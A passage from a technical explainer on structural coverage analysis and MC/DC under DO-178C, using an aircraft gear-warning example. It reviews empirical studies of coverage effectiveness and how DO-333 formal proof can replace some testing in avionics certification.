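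A manager who looked only at coverage would prefer the tests copied from the code, even though they found no errors. Once the programmer changes "or" to "and", the four tests based on the requirement all pass and give full MC/DC. TFF was missing only because the code had the wrong structure.

Incomplete coverage can even be the only sign of a fault. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement that an output be true when A is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The programmer typed B in place of A, so the code checks whether B is true and exactly one of B and C is true. The faulty code passes all four requirements-based tests, which reviewers had accepted.

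The tests would give full MC/DC on correct code, but not on this code. In the faulty version, the output is false whenever B is false, which hides the result of comparing B with C. An engineer looking for the missing case would go back to the requirement and might try A true, B false and C true. The requirement specifies true for these inputs but the code returns false, so the new test exposes the fault.

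The layout of the code also affects the result. Suppose the programmer splits the faulty gear warning into two lines, one that stores "S or U" as X and one that returns "L and X". The tests TTF, FFT and TFF give full MC/DC on each line separately. If the expression were on one line, the same tests would leave U uncovered, because U is true only in FFT, where the aircraft is high and the warning stays off whatever U is. Hayhurst and colleagues give an equivalent example and conclude that covering the parts of a decision does not always cover the whole decision.

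### How a team may resolve a gap

NASA's software engineering handbook lists four possible causes of a coverage gap, each requiring a different response. Hayhurst and colleagues take much the same four from DO-178B.

| Cause | Example in the gear warning | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | No test has the gear down | Adds a test based on the existing requirement |
| Inadequate requirements | The code ignores brief flickers from a leg sensor, which the aircraft needs, but no requirement mentions this | Writes the missing requirement, then tests it |
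| Extraneous or dead code | A leftover routine formats sensor readings for a display that no longer exists | Removes the code |
| Deactivated code | The program also contains functions for another aircraft model with five gear legs | Shows that this code cannot run by accident on the present aircraft, or tests it in the configuration that uses it |

In Chilenski's experience, the most common cause is a design or coding decision that nobody wrote down. The sensor flicker is a typical case. A programmer discovers that one leg sensor briefly loses contact on a rough runway and adds a short delay without recording it. The delay may be sensible, but it should have led to a derived requirement so that the safety engineers could ask whether a late warning matters. They can ask this once the coverage analysis finds the delay and the team writes the requirement.

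Some coverage gaps are less serious. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give the example of a requirement for an output that is true when exactly one of A and B is true. The tests TT, TF and FT look reasonable. But if the programmer writes (A or B) and not (A and B), these tests don't give full MC/DC, because the case with both inputs false is missing. The requirement already gives false as the expected result for that case, so the team only needs to add the test.

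Chilenski argues that when tests leave code unexercised, improving the requirements-based tests teaches the team what the system is supposed to do. It would be quicker to generate tests directly from the uncovered code, by reading it, choosing inputs that reach it, and recording the output. He calls this "the first temptation" and deliberately leaves it out of his diagram of the process.

The four causes call for different responses, so the team also has a practical reason to find out why the code is there. A test copied from the code would close the gap in all four cases without anyone asking. The team would keep dead code that it should have removed, and the safety engineers would never hear about the delay in the sensor function.

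The engineer may still use the unexercised code to see which situation lacks a test. If no requirement covers that situation, the engineer has to find out whether the aircraft needs the code. NASA allows teams to close coverage gaps by inspection or analysis, which can help with defensive code that no practical test can reach.

A gap may also come from a wider weakness in how the team chooses tests. In Chilenski's example, coverage is low because testers paid too little attention to error conditions. Adding a test for each uncovered line would raise coverage but leave the weakness in place. He recommends that the team improve its general method for deriving tests from requirements, then use it to write the additional tests.

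### Code that nobody asked for

Suppose the gear warning is correct except for one extra branch. If a maintenance switch is on, the function returns "off"; otherwise it returns L and S and U. A mechanic asked for this so the alarm would stay quiet while the aircraft stood on jacks with its wheels up, and nobody recorded the request.

The requirement doesn't mention a maintenance switch, so the requirements-based tests leave it off. The tests TTT, FTT, TFT and TTF all pass. The coverage analysis then shows that the statement returning "off" for maintenance never ran. Even statement coverage reveals this, so a Level C project would find it too.

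A tester who works from the code would turn the switch on, apply TTT, see that the warning is off, and record "off" as the expected result. That would complete coverage but leave a switch that can silence the gear warning in flight. If the tester works from the requirement instead, the expected result for the same inputs is "on", because the requirement makes no exception for maintenance. The test fails, and the team has to decide whether to remove the branch or ask for a change to the requirement that allows silence only on the ground. Changing the requirement would also mean changing the code, which doesn't currently check whether the aircraft is flying.

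The programmer could have hidden the same behaviour in a single expression, L and S and U and not M, where M means that the maintenance switch is on. The four tests all keep M false but still give full statement and decision coverage. Only MC/DC shows that nobody has tested the effect of M. A Level A project would find the extra condition this way, but a Level B project might not.

Unwanted code can also escape all three measures if it runs during every test. For example, a line in the gear-warning function might reset a counter belonging to another system each time the function is called. The probes would record that the line ran, but no test would check the counter. FAQ 43's stricter meaning of "exercised" matters here because somebody has to trace the line to a requirement and compare its behaviour with that requirement, and this line has no requirement.

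### A requirement that nobody coded

Suppose the document also requires the warning to stay off during a go-around, the climb after a crew abandons a landing. The crew normally raises the gear while the aircraft is still low, so an alarm at that moment would distract them.

The programmer overlooks this requirement and writes only L and S and U. The four usual tests pass and give full MC/DC. They execute every statement and show the effect of every condition, so the list of gaps is empty. The missing inhibit can't appear on the list because coverage measures only code that exists.

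The earlier step, requirements coverage analysis, has to catch this omission. The reviewer finds no test of the go-around requirement, so a tester writes one in which the aircraft is low and slow with its gear up during a go-around, and the warning is expected to be off. The program turns the warning on, and the test fails. A reviewer who traces the requirement to the code should also notice that no code implements it.

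The argument for structural coverage in DO-248A's FAQ 43 relies on two checks. Requirements-based testing should show that the program properly implements all the intended functions, and structural coverage analysis should show that all the existing code is reachable and adequately tested. Together they give more confidence that there are no unintended functions. Only the first check can detect missing code, so a team loses that ability if it neglects requirements coverage because code coverage looks complete.

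### Connections between functions, and the compiled program

Software can have full MC/DC on every function and still fail when the functions run together. At Levels A to C, the team must therefore also analyse data coupling (how software components depend on each other's data) and control coupling (how they affect each other's execution).

The gear warning has both data coupling and control coupling. The data coupling is through *all_locked*, which the sensor function works out and the warning function uses. The control coupling includes the order in which the functions run. If the program calls the warning function before the sensor function, the warning will use an old value. Testing the two functions separately would not show this, because the tester supplies *all_locked* directly.

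Pothon explains that this objective concerns the quality of the tests. The team analyses how well the requirements-based tests exercised the interfaces, while other reviews check whether the interface design is right. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) adds that data coupling analysis and control coupling analysis serve different purposes and that a project needs both. It also points out that both analyses depend on good design work, such as specifying the interfaces.

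Tests that cover the source code may still miss parts of the compiled code, because a compiler can turn one line of source into several machine instructions, including branches the programmer never wrote. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by the testing author Boris Beizer that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code might cover 75 percent or less of the statements in the compiled object code.

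DO-178C allows a team to measure coverage on the source code, the object code or the final executable. At Level A, the team must also find any compiled code that does not trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that this extra work applies only to the instructions the team can't trace, and that it doesn't require repeating the whole MC/DC analysis on the object code, as is commonly believed. DO-178C made this verification a separate objective, and Pothon notes that it now covers the linker and other tools that help produce the executable, as well as the compiler.

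Tools can do part of structural coverage analysis. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, by Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska, describes two tools built for an Airbus control system, one that traces source code to object code and one that analyses coupling. The certification authorities accepted the resulting process for Level A.

### What a coverage figure cannot establish

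Coverage analysis can detect code that has no test, and it often leads the team to code that has no requirement. But a coverage tool records only what happens inside the program while the tests run, not who wrote a test, what that person was reading while writing it, or whether the expected result is right. The four tests TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT produced the same coverage on the faulty gear warning whether their expected results came from the code or from the requirement.

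Under DO-178C, only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage. People have to check that the tests meet this condition, and Pothon notes that the team may need an analysis to show that they do. A reviewer can begin with the trace from each test to its requirement. A test without a trace needs an explanation, but a trace alone proves little, since anyone can write a test from the code and attach a requirement number afterwards.

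Suppose the gear-warning file contains the test TFT, with "on" as its expected result and a trace to the correct requirement. The paperwork is complete, so a reviewer will notice the error only by reading the requirement and working out the result again for an aircraft that is low and fast with its gear up. Hayhurst and colleagues assume that someone has already done this, so their method for assessing MC/DC does not check whether the tests are correct.

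Independence makes a copied or mistaken expected result less likely at Levels A and B, because a second person would have to make the same mistake or copy the result from the program. At Level C, the programmer may also write the tests, so one misreading of the requirement could end up in both the code and the expected results, and full statement coverage would not reveal it.

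## Does the evidence support the rule?

One claim in the debate about structural coverage is that coverage is a poor target, because tests written to reach 100 percent can still miss many faults. A separate claim is that coverage is a useful check, because it shows what other tests have missed. DO-178C assumes both. It forbids teams to write tests that merely fit the uncovered code, but requires them to find that code and explain it.

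Most experiments on these claims use mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate change, such as "or" in place of "and". Researchers run a test suite (a set of tests) on the original program and on every mutant, and count the mutants that give a different result. The mutants stand in for real faults. In *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined whether this is reasonable, and later researchers cite the paper as finding a significant correlation between detecting mutants and detecting real faults.

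This method treats the original program as correct, so the expected results are always right and the experiments compare ways of choosing inputs. They cannot show what happens when a tester copies expected results from faulty code. The case against doing that still depends on the reasoning in FAQ 44 and the probability argument.

### Coverage as a check on a satellite's software

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tried DO-178B's testing procedure on the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a science satellite MIT built for NASA. The program had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, and a software failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. Dupuy and Leveson tested the program against its specification, measured MC/DC, and then added tests for whatever those tests had not covered.

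The functional tests exposed several errors. One threshold was 1.7453 instead of 0.0017453, a thousand times too high. In one mode, the software skipped a required delay when a particular parameter triggered the change to another mode. A bad initialisation could make a timer negative, which should never happen, and the satellite could then change modes too early.

The coverage analysis found gaps mainly in the error handling. For example, nobody had simulated a communication error with the sensors. Most of the added tests passed, but some exposed new errors. When a test selected an invalid magnetometer (a magnetic field sensor), the program crashed because it used a pointer it had never set. When one sun sensor reported an error, the program discarded the readings from all of them, which was sensible during a brief communication fault but not if the sensor had failed permanently.

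Another error was found because a condition in the code would not change value. An early version of the program recorded the solar paddles as 0 for stowed or 1 for deployed. The programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value for "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. When the paddles were deployed, the controller therefore calculated the satellite's motion as if they were stowed. The two calculations gave similar results, so nobody noticed the error in the functional tests. The error also blocked a mode change, which the functional tests did not try because the specification did not mention it.

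Dupuy and Leveson conclude that every added test concerned an important feature of the software. The functional tests had missed these features for four reasons: someone forgot a case, the logic needed specially designed tests, the specification omitted a feature, or an error had too small an effect to notice. The analysis also found code that could never run, and the team removed it.

This is good evidence that coverage can be a useful check, but it comes from one program. No second team spent the same time on more functional tests, so the study cannot show whether coverage analysis was the best use of that time. The study is also weak evidence for the rule against deriving tests from code. Some of the added tests were for features with no specification, so somebody had to judge what the right result was. Under DO-178C, the team would have had to write the missing requirements first.

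### How much code do requirements-based tests reach?

In *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing* (2006), Whalen, Rajan and colleagues measured how much of a system its requirements-based tests exercise. They used a model of a flight guidance system similar to those the avionics company Rockwell Collins produces. Two of the researchers and another colleague had already translated the system's 293 requirements into logical formulas and proved that the model satisfied them.

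The researchers generated three test suites with a model checker, a program that searches the states a system can reach. They gave it the false claim that no run of the model could satisfy a certain condition. The model checker returned a sequence of inputs that satisfied the condition, and they used that sequence as a test.

| What each suite had to show | Tests | Decision coverage of the model | MC/DC of the model |
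|---|---|---|---|
| Each requirement holds in one example | 293 | 46.42% | 0.32% |
| Each requirement holds in an example where its "if" part is true | 293 | 85.75% | 23.87% |
| Each condition in each requirement affects whether it holds | 715 | 83.02% | 53.53% |

The first row is so low because many requirements have the form "if A, then B next", and a test can satisfy such a requirement by never making A true. For example, a test that kept the aircraft at 10,000 feet would satisfy "if the aircraft is low, slow and gear-up, sound the warning" without checking whether the warning sounds. A trace table may therefore show a test for every requirement even when those tests exercise almost none of the logic.

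The most demanding suite applied the idea behind MC/DC to the requirements, yet it reached only about half of the model's MC/DC. Whalen and colleagues blame this partly on the wording of the requirements. For example, one required the system to be active in "independent mode". The model defined that mode with six conditions, but the requirement mentioned only its name, so the tests did not need to vary the conditions. When the researchers wrote a requirement that defined the mode, they got 13 more tests.

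The gear warning would have the same problem if its requirement were "sound the warning when *unsafe_landing* is true" and only the code defined *unsafe_landing*. A tester could follow that requirement perfectly and never vary the speed. Whalen and colleagues call such requirements partly circular, because they use concepts from the model to specify what the model should do.

The researchers also found problems before they ran any tests. Their method called for 887 demonstrations that a condition mattered, but for 172 of them no test could exist because the condition made no difference to whether the requirement held. In many of these cases the model did more than the requirement demanded, but others revealed weaknesses in the requirements that nobody had noticed.

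Low coverage can therefore come from weak requirements as well as weak tests, which supports using coverage as a check. However, Whalen and colleagues measured coverage and not faults, and the model checker found the inputs by searching the model, so the tests were not fully independent of the model.

In *One evaluation of model-based testing and its automation* (2017), no suite covered more than 79 percent of the model, and the suite with the highest coverage came from the person who had built the model. High coverage may partly reflect how well the tester knows the structure under test, which is the knowledge that independence is meant to limit.

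### Coverage as a target

Once tools could generate tests automatically, a team could get full coverage without consulting a requirement. In *Testing Strategies for Model-Based Development* (2006), Heimdahl, Whalen and colleagues tried this on a flight guidance model. They made 72 faulty versions of the model and compared six coverage targets with random testing.

The random suite of 100 tests detected 66 of the 72 faults. A suite of 115 tests that made every control variable take every possible value detected only 32. A suite of 537 tests generated for one version of the MC/DC target detected 70, and a suite of 334 generated for a stricter version detected all 72. The paper's text describes the coverage-based suites as consistently worse than random testing, but according to the results table only two of the six were. The random suite was much smaller than the successful ones, so the comparison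 depends on whether one counts total faults or faults per test.

Gay, Staats and colleagues controlled for test suite size in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They used seven systems: four from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. For each system they created 250 mutants and removed those they could show behaved like the original. They used a model checker to generate tests aimed at a coverage target, and compared these with random suites of the same total length.

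They also tried coverage as a supplement, starting with 1,000 random tests and keeping only those that added coverage. For MC/DC, the table gives the median percentage of mutants that each kind of suite detected when the tests checked only the system's outputs. Each kind of suite has its own random comparison because the suites differed in size.

| System | Generated for MC/DC | Random, same size | Random, filtered by MC/DC | Random, same size |
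|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral flight guidance | 79.8 | 93.4 | 89.7 | 87.7 |
| Vertical flight guidance | 59.3 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 76.6 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6 | 36.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Infusion pump manager | 31.6 | 11.3 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Infusion pump alarms | 40.5 | 14.6 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

The tests generated for MC/DC did worse than random tests on all four Rockwell Collins systems. They did much better than random tests on the other three, but still missed more than half of the mutants. The difference probably depends on how hard the code is to reach. Random tests came close to full MC/DC on the Rockwell Collins systems but covered much less of the others. A few random inputs are unlikely to complete a shuttle docking, whereas a model checker can find the required steps.

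Much of the weakness came from faults whose effects never reached an output. When the tests also checked every internal variable, the MC/DC suite for the first part of the cockpit display detected 88.6 percent of the mutants instead of 18.6 percent. For example, the gear warning might pass through another function that silences all alarms during a self-test. A test performed during the self-test can show that height changes the warning, and so count towards MC/DC, while the loudspeaker stays silent. A tester who checks only the loudspeaker would miss a fault in the warning.

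Gay and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter target, observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach an output. Tests generated for this target detected 90.5 percent of the mutants in that part of the display, compared with 83.5 percent for random tests of the same size. On all seven systems, they did better than random tests when only outputs were checked, so a better target can remove part of the problem.

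The infusion pump also had ten known real faults. The researchers generated tests from the faulty version, as a team would if it had not yet found the faults. In the worst comparison, the share of tests that failed was 93.4 percent lower for the coverage-directed suite than for the random one. One of the faults was missing code to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel an infusion. Inputs chosen from a program tend to miss faults of this kind.

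The evidence for coverage as a supplement is positive but modest. Filtering random tests by MC/DC improved three of the four Rockwell Collins results by roughly two to five percentage points and made no significant difference to the fourth. But an aviation team does much more than a program that filters tests, because it has to ask why each coverage gap exists and return to the requirements. The HETE-2 study is closer to that process but had no comparison group.

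### Rewriting a decision to make coverage easier

Splitting a decision over several lines, as in the two-line version of the faulty gear warning, can make MC/DC easier to reach without changing what the program does, but it can also leave the fault hidden. The tests TTT, FTF, FFT and TFF give full MC/DC on each of the two lines. All four pass, even when their expected results come from the requirement, because only TTF and TFT expose the fault. If the expression is written on one line, full MC/DC requires both TTF and TFT, and both fail.

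Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured this effect on the four Rockwell Collins systems. They made two versions of each system that behaved identically, one with many simple expressions and one with fewer, more complex expressions. For each version, they generated test suites with full achievable MC/DC and ran them on mutants of that version, again checking only outputs. All figures are medians.

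| System | Tests needed: simple / complex | Mutants detected: simple / complex | MC/DC of the simple version's tests on the complex version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 27 / 450 | 1.5% / 67.8% | 13.1% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 69 / 250 | 85.0% / 88.8% | 53.3% |
| Vertical flight guidance | 68 / 334 | 51.2% / 85.6% | 32.0% |
| Lateral flight guidance | 28 / 63 | 61.0% / 74.9% | 67.7% |

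In the first row, 27 tests were enough for full MC/DC but detected almost nothing. The complex version needed far more tests, which may account for some of the improvement. When the tests also checked every internal variable, the suites for the simple versions did slightly better than those for the complex versions, because the simple versions store far more intermediate results. The researchers consider this checking too expensive for most projects.

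They recommend measuring MC/DC on the complex version even if the team uses the simple one in flight. Otherwise a company can save money on testing by splitting complex decisions into simpler ones and still report 100 percent coverage. Programmers also split expressions for good reasons, such as readability, so code that needs few tests doesn't imply that anyone was trying to cheat.

This result most weakens the use of coverage as a target. A gap still shows that something lacks a test, but full coverage means less when the decisions are simple. Requirements-based tests offer some protection, since their number doesn't depend on how the programmer arranged the code. A tester working from the gear-warning requirement would write TTF and TFT for either version of the code.

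### Coverage and the size of a test suite

The best-known criticism of coverage comes from ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They made 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the developers' tests, with 1,000 suites of each size, and measured how well coverage predicted the number of mutants a suite detected.

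The researchers measured how closely coverage tracked effectiveness using Kendall's correlation, for which 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 means no relationship. When they ignored suite size, the correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites usually have more coverage and detect more mutants, so they also compared suites of the same size. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to roughly zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. More demanding forms of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage did.

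Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage can identify under-tested code but should not be a quality target. They add that DO-178B's MC/DC requirement may raise costs without necessarily raising quality.

That last step goes beyond their data. They measured a criterion related to MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions in a decision, rather than MC/DC itself. Even the developers' complete suites achieved only 9 to 70 percent of it, so none of the smaller suites could approach the full coverage that aviation requires. Some earlier studies had found that coverage matters mainly when it is very high, and Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed such an effect.

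Their method of comparing random suites of equal size shows whether a higher coverage score predicts a better suite, but not whether investigating a coverage gap finds a fault. A team uses a gap to decide which test to add, and adding that test makes the suite larger. Comparing only suites of equal size therefore also removes part of what makes coverage useful as a check.

*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) compared suites across many open-source projects, because a developer normally has one suite to judge, not thousands. It found that coverage predicted mutant detection, and that statement coverage was the best predictor. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), by a researcher in mutation analysis, responded to public discussion of Inozemtseva and Holmes's result by pointing out that they had found a strong relationship before controlling for suite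 size.

Holmes returned to the question with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020). They compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing, and proposed a way to estimate how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. Researchers were still studying how to account for suite size six years after the original study.

More recent work suggests that tests generated from one program's code can be useful for testing a different program that does the same job. In an experiment reported in *Cross-coverage testing of functionally equivalent programs* (2023), adding such tests increased coverage more than adding the same number of random tests in all but one reported case. A second implementation may contain a special case that the first programmer forgot. But the experiment measured coverage, not faults, and somebody would still have to establish the correct result for each input.

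### Does MC/DC find enough to justify its cost?

Industry critics say that MC/DC is very expensive and finds few errors, especially few that affect safety. In the 1999 survey, most respondents called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive. However, Dupuy and Leveson point out that the critics had published no data to support their claims, since companies prefer not to reveal their testing results.

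On HETE-2, measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. The share might be larger on other projects, because the HETE-2 specification closely matched the structure of the code and the functional tests had therefore already covered much of the code.

Dupuy and Leveson answer that replacing MC/DC with decision coverage, a weaker standard, would have removed little of this cost. Only 11 percent of the program's decisions combined several conditions, and for the rest the two standards require the same tests. Dupuy and Leveson also found one problem that only MC/DC exposed, because it required a test of the second condition in an expression.

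However, Dupuy and Leveson say that problem would have done no damage. The more important paddle error would also have shown up under decision coverage. They consider this luck, since it depended on an "or" where a similar expression had an "and". Even so, their results support coverage analysis in general much better than they support paying extra for MC/DC. They also don't give the total number of errors or hours, so nobody can calculate the hours spent per error.

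The experiments on program structure further complicate the defence. MC/DC took little effort on HETE-2 because the decisions were simple, but it also requires the least beyond decision coverage when decisions are simple. Dupuy and Leveson add that the programmers had replaced complex expressions with nested "if" statements, which are harder to read and easier to get wrong. One of the errors the functional tests exposed, the missing delay, was in that kind of code.

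## What replaces tests and coverage when code is proved?

Tests and coverage figures depend on running the program, but a prover analyzes only its source code. If a team proved the gear-warning function and ran no tests, a coverage tool would report zero percent, even though the proof would have checked the function more thoroughly than any practical set of tests could.

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only briefly, as a possible alternative. DO-333, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), sets out which objectives change when a project uses them. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) explains the draft on behalf of the subgroup writing it. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the published version and the experience of Airbus and Dassault-Aviation.

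### What a proof may stand in for

DO-333 recognises three kinds of formal analysis. Deductive methods derive the postcondition from the code by logical steps. Model checking explores every state a model of the software can reach and, if a property fails, produces an example of the failure. Abstract interpretation calculates with ranges instead of single values. For example, if the height lies between 0 and 50,000 feet and the program subtracts 800, the result lies between −800 and 49,200. A signed 16-bit variable holds at most 32,767, so the tool would warn that the result might not fit.

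A project can use these methods in place of many reviews, such as checks that requirements don't contradict each other or that source code complies with its low-level requirements, and in place of some tests, including robustness tests. Proof suits "always" and "never" requirements better than testing does because, as Brown and colleagues point out, no finite set of tests can establish them. For example, tests can't establish that the warning never sounds at or above 800 feet in any sequence of events.

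A team that uses proof in place of tests has to justify the method. Its notation must have an exact mathematical meaning, and its analysis must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when the property might be false. The team must also write down and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send.

The formal statement must also match the English requirement. Brown and colleagues ask for a review or analysis to show that it is "a conservative representation of the informal requirement", which means roughly that any program satisfying the formula should also satisfy the English. Suppose an engineer translates "at least one leg is not locked down" as "no leg is locked down". A program that satisfies this formula gives no warning when only one leg jams, yet the proof still succeeds. Such mistakes are harder to see when the formula is further from the wording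 of the requirement.

Derived requirements need human review too. A prover can confirm that the input function returns zero feet whenever the altimeter marks its reading as invalid, but not whether returning zero is sensible during a slow climb.

### Why some tests remain

The prover usually works on source code, but the aircraft runs compiled code. DO-333 therefore adds an objective called property preservation, which requires the team to show that what it proved about the source still holds after compilation. Moy and Ledinot say that companies rarely qualify the compiler, because of the effort, and more often examine its output.

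AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, a guide from a company that sells compilers and proof tools, calls property preservation an open topic and offers two approaches. One extends the Level A analysis of compiled code that doesn't trace to the source, so that it also covers code that does. The other uses SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof, whose contracts can be checked while the program runs. The team runs its higher-level tests once with the contract checks switched on. If no check fails, AdaCore concludes that the compiler has translated the behaviour properly. This takes little effort, but unlike proof, it covers only some inputs.

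A proof also depends on things outside the source code. A proof about the gear-warning function assumes that *all_locked* arrives on time and that the leg sensors are wired to the right pins. Brown and colleagues write that testing of the executable code "will always remain mandatory". AdaCore quotes similar wording from a DO-333 example in which a prover checks a routine that inspects flash memory, but functional tests are still needed to establish that the overall system is correct.

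### Proof at Airbus and Dassault

Airbus started moving formal methods from research projects to its avionics teams in 2001. One of these methods, unit proof, has replaced some of the testing for parts of the critical software on the A400M military transport and the A380 and A350 airliners.

During detailed design, an engineer writes a contract that states the low-level requirements as preconditions and postconditions and specifies which inputs each output may depend on. An engineer then writes the function in C. The proof tool extracts the data and control flow from the C code, and the engineer compares that flow with the design. Finally, the tool tries to prove the postconditions, and the engineer analyses the results. Because the contract exists before the code, it is hard to copy the contract from the code.

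Airbus used unit proof under DO-178B, so it had to agree this with the authorities as an alternative means of compliance. It still writes its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the integrated software, including timing and behaviour that depends on the hardware. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof takes less effort overall than unit testing even with the extra analysis of compiled code, largely because it makes maintenance easier. The proof process runs automatically when somebody changes a function.

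Dassault's work, which began in 2004, was more experimental. The team studied flight control software for Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines of C that a tool generates from a graphical model. They wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate a few hundred assertions in the model, most of them limits on a value. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of these, and deductive methods handled the rest.

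Setting up the analysis took a specialist about a month. The manual analysis it replaced also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release, so the switch saved roughly a person-month on each release after the first. Dassault had never tested these properties, and designing such tests had looked costly and inconclusive, so the saving doesn't show that proof is cheaper than testing. Both companies' results also come from their own engineers, who helped write Moy and Ledinot's article.

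*DO-333 Case Studies*, which NASA commissioned from Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012, is a public example. In it, Cofer and Miller apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system with two channels, and show what certification evidence each method could supply. They don't present the work as a complete certification effort.

### Covering each requirement

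Structural coverage analysis is used to find missing tests, inadequate requirements, and unneeded code. A measure such as MC/DC has no meaning for an analysis that doesn't execute the code, so Brown and colleagues started from these purposes when looking for a replacement. DO-333 has four substitute checks, which Moy and Ledinot call cover, complete, dataflow and extraneous.

The cover check replaces the search for missing tests. A proof covers every combination of speed and gear position that its assumptions allow, while a set of tests can miss an awkward one. The proof doesn't cover inputs that its assumptions exclude, so the team has to list those assumptions and verify each one.

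Suppose the gear-warning function has the precondition that *height* is not negative, and the programmer stores the height in an unsigned 16-bit variable. The proof succeeds. Just above the runway, the altimeter sends −2 feet, which the variable stores as 65,534. The aircraft appears to be high, so the warning stays off with the wheels up. The proof was correct, but it didn't apply to this input because the reading violated the precondition. To complete the cover check, somebody would have to show that the altimeter can't send a negative height, or that the input function removes such readings first.

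Other assumptions come from the functions a program calls. SPARK's prover analyses one function at a time and assumes that any function called from it meets its contract. If the code that works out *all_locked* is in C, the prover can't analyse it, and the proof of the warning depends on an unproved claim. AdaCore suggests testing such a function with its contract checks switched on, and calls this combination of proof and testing hybrid verification. Dassault dealt with abnormal inputs by giving the tool wider ranges, so the analysis included them.

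### Unintended data flow and extraneous code

Structural coverage can reveal behaviour that nobody requested, but a proof against a full postcondition often does this better. In the earlier example of a maintenance switch, the programmer had written `L and S and U and not M`, and tests at Level B could miss the effect of M. A proof of this code fails because, when the aircraft is low and slow with its gear up and the switch is on, the postcondition requires a warning and the code gives none.

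But the postcondition covers only the outputs it mentions. In an earlier example, a line in the gear-warning function reset another system's counter each time the function ran. All three coverage measures missed it, and a postcondition about the warning alone would miss it too. The dataflow check is meant to catch this kind of fault. The design lists which variables a function may read and change, and which inputs may affect each output, and a tool compares the code with that list. In SPARK, the programmer writes the list into the function's specification, and the prover would report the counter because it isn't on the list. Dassault specified the data flows in its graphical model and relied on a qualified code generator not to add others.

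The remaining case is code that can never run, which can't make a proof fail because it has no effect on any result. Suppose a branch in the gear warning runs only if the height is both below 800 and above 900. The proof succeeds whatever the branch contains, but a later change to the condition might let the branch run.

According to Moy and Ledinot, DO-333 specifies that teams look for extraneous code by "review or analysis (other than formal)". The reason is a result from computability theory that no tool can find all such code in every program without raising too many false alarms to be useful, and a tool that misses some is unsound. Airbus has an independent reader check the source code specifically for unreachable parts. Coverage analysis has an advantage here because it at least gives the reader a list of lines that never ran.

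Airbus argues that any code that can run has been proved, so it can't affect the function's results in a way the low-level requirements don't specify. The argument holds only if those requirements specify every result.

### Why completeness is the hardest check

Structural coverage can expose an inadequate requirement when no test runs a piece of code that turns out to be necessary. When code is proved instead of tested, a direct check that the requirements are complete with respect to the intended function replaces this. Under DO-333, the requirements must specify the required output for every input condition and, for every output, the input conditions that produce it.

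Tools can do part of this. Suppose an engineer splits the gear-warning contract into cases:

- At 800 feet or higher, the warning is off.
- Below 800 feet at 160 knots or more, the warning is off.
- Below 800 feet and below 160 knots with a leg unlocked, the warning is on.

A prover can check that the cases don't overlap and together cover all the inputs. Here it would report a gap, because no case applies when the aircraft is low and slow with its gear down. For the second condition, a simple tool can check that every output appears in every case.

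A postcondition can mention an output without fully specifying it, though. AdaCore's guide contains a small procedure meant to replace every occurrence of one number, X, in a list with another, Y. Its postcondition requires that the new list contain Y wherever the old list contained X, but places no condition on the other elements. A procedure that replaced each X with Y and set every other number to zero would satisfy it. AdaCore uses the example to explain how the prover handles calls between functions, so it shouldn't be taken as a model specification. But the gap is easy to overlook, and a tool that only checks whether the postcondition mentions the list would miss it. Researchers can measure such gaps by counting how many mutants satisfy the specification.

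More seriously, the tool can compare the cases only with the inputs that somebody thought to include. The contract for the gear warning can specify an output for every height, speed and gear position and still omit the rule that the warning stays off during a go-around. Tracing will expose the omission if the high-level requirements contain that rule. If nobody wrote it down, finding it requires somebody who knows how crews fly a go-around. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods can't solve the general problem of finding all missing requirements.

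How far a proof can replace testing depends partly on the requirements. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012) gives two objectives for testing airborne software. The first is to show that the software satisfies its requirements, and the second is to show with high confidence that errors that could lead to unacceptable failures have been removed. Rockwell Collins considers formal methods able to meet both, sometimes better than tests do, but they can meet the second only if the requirements rule out those errors.

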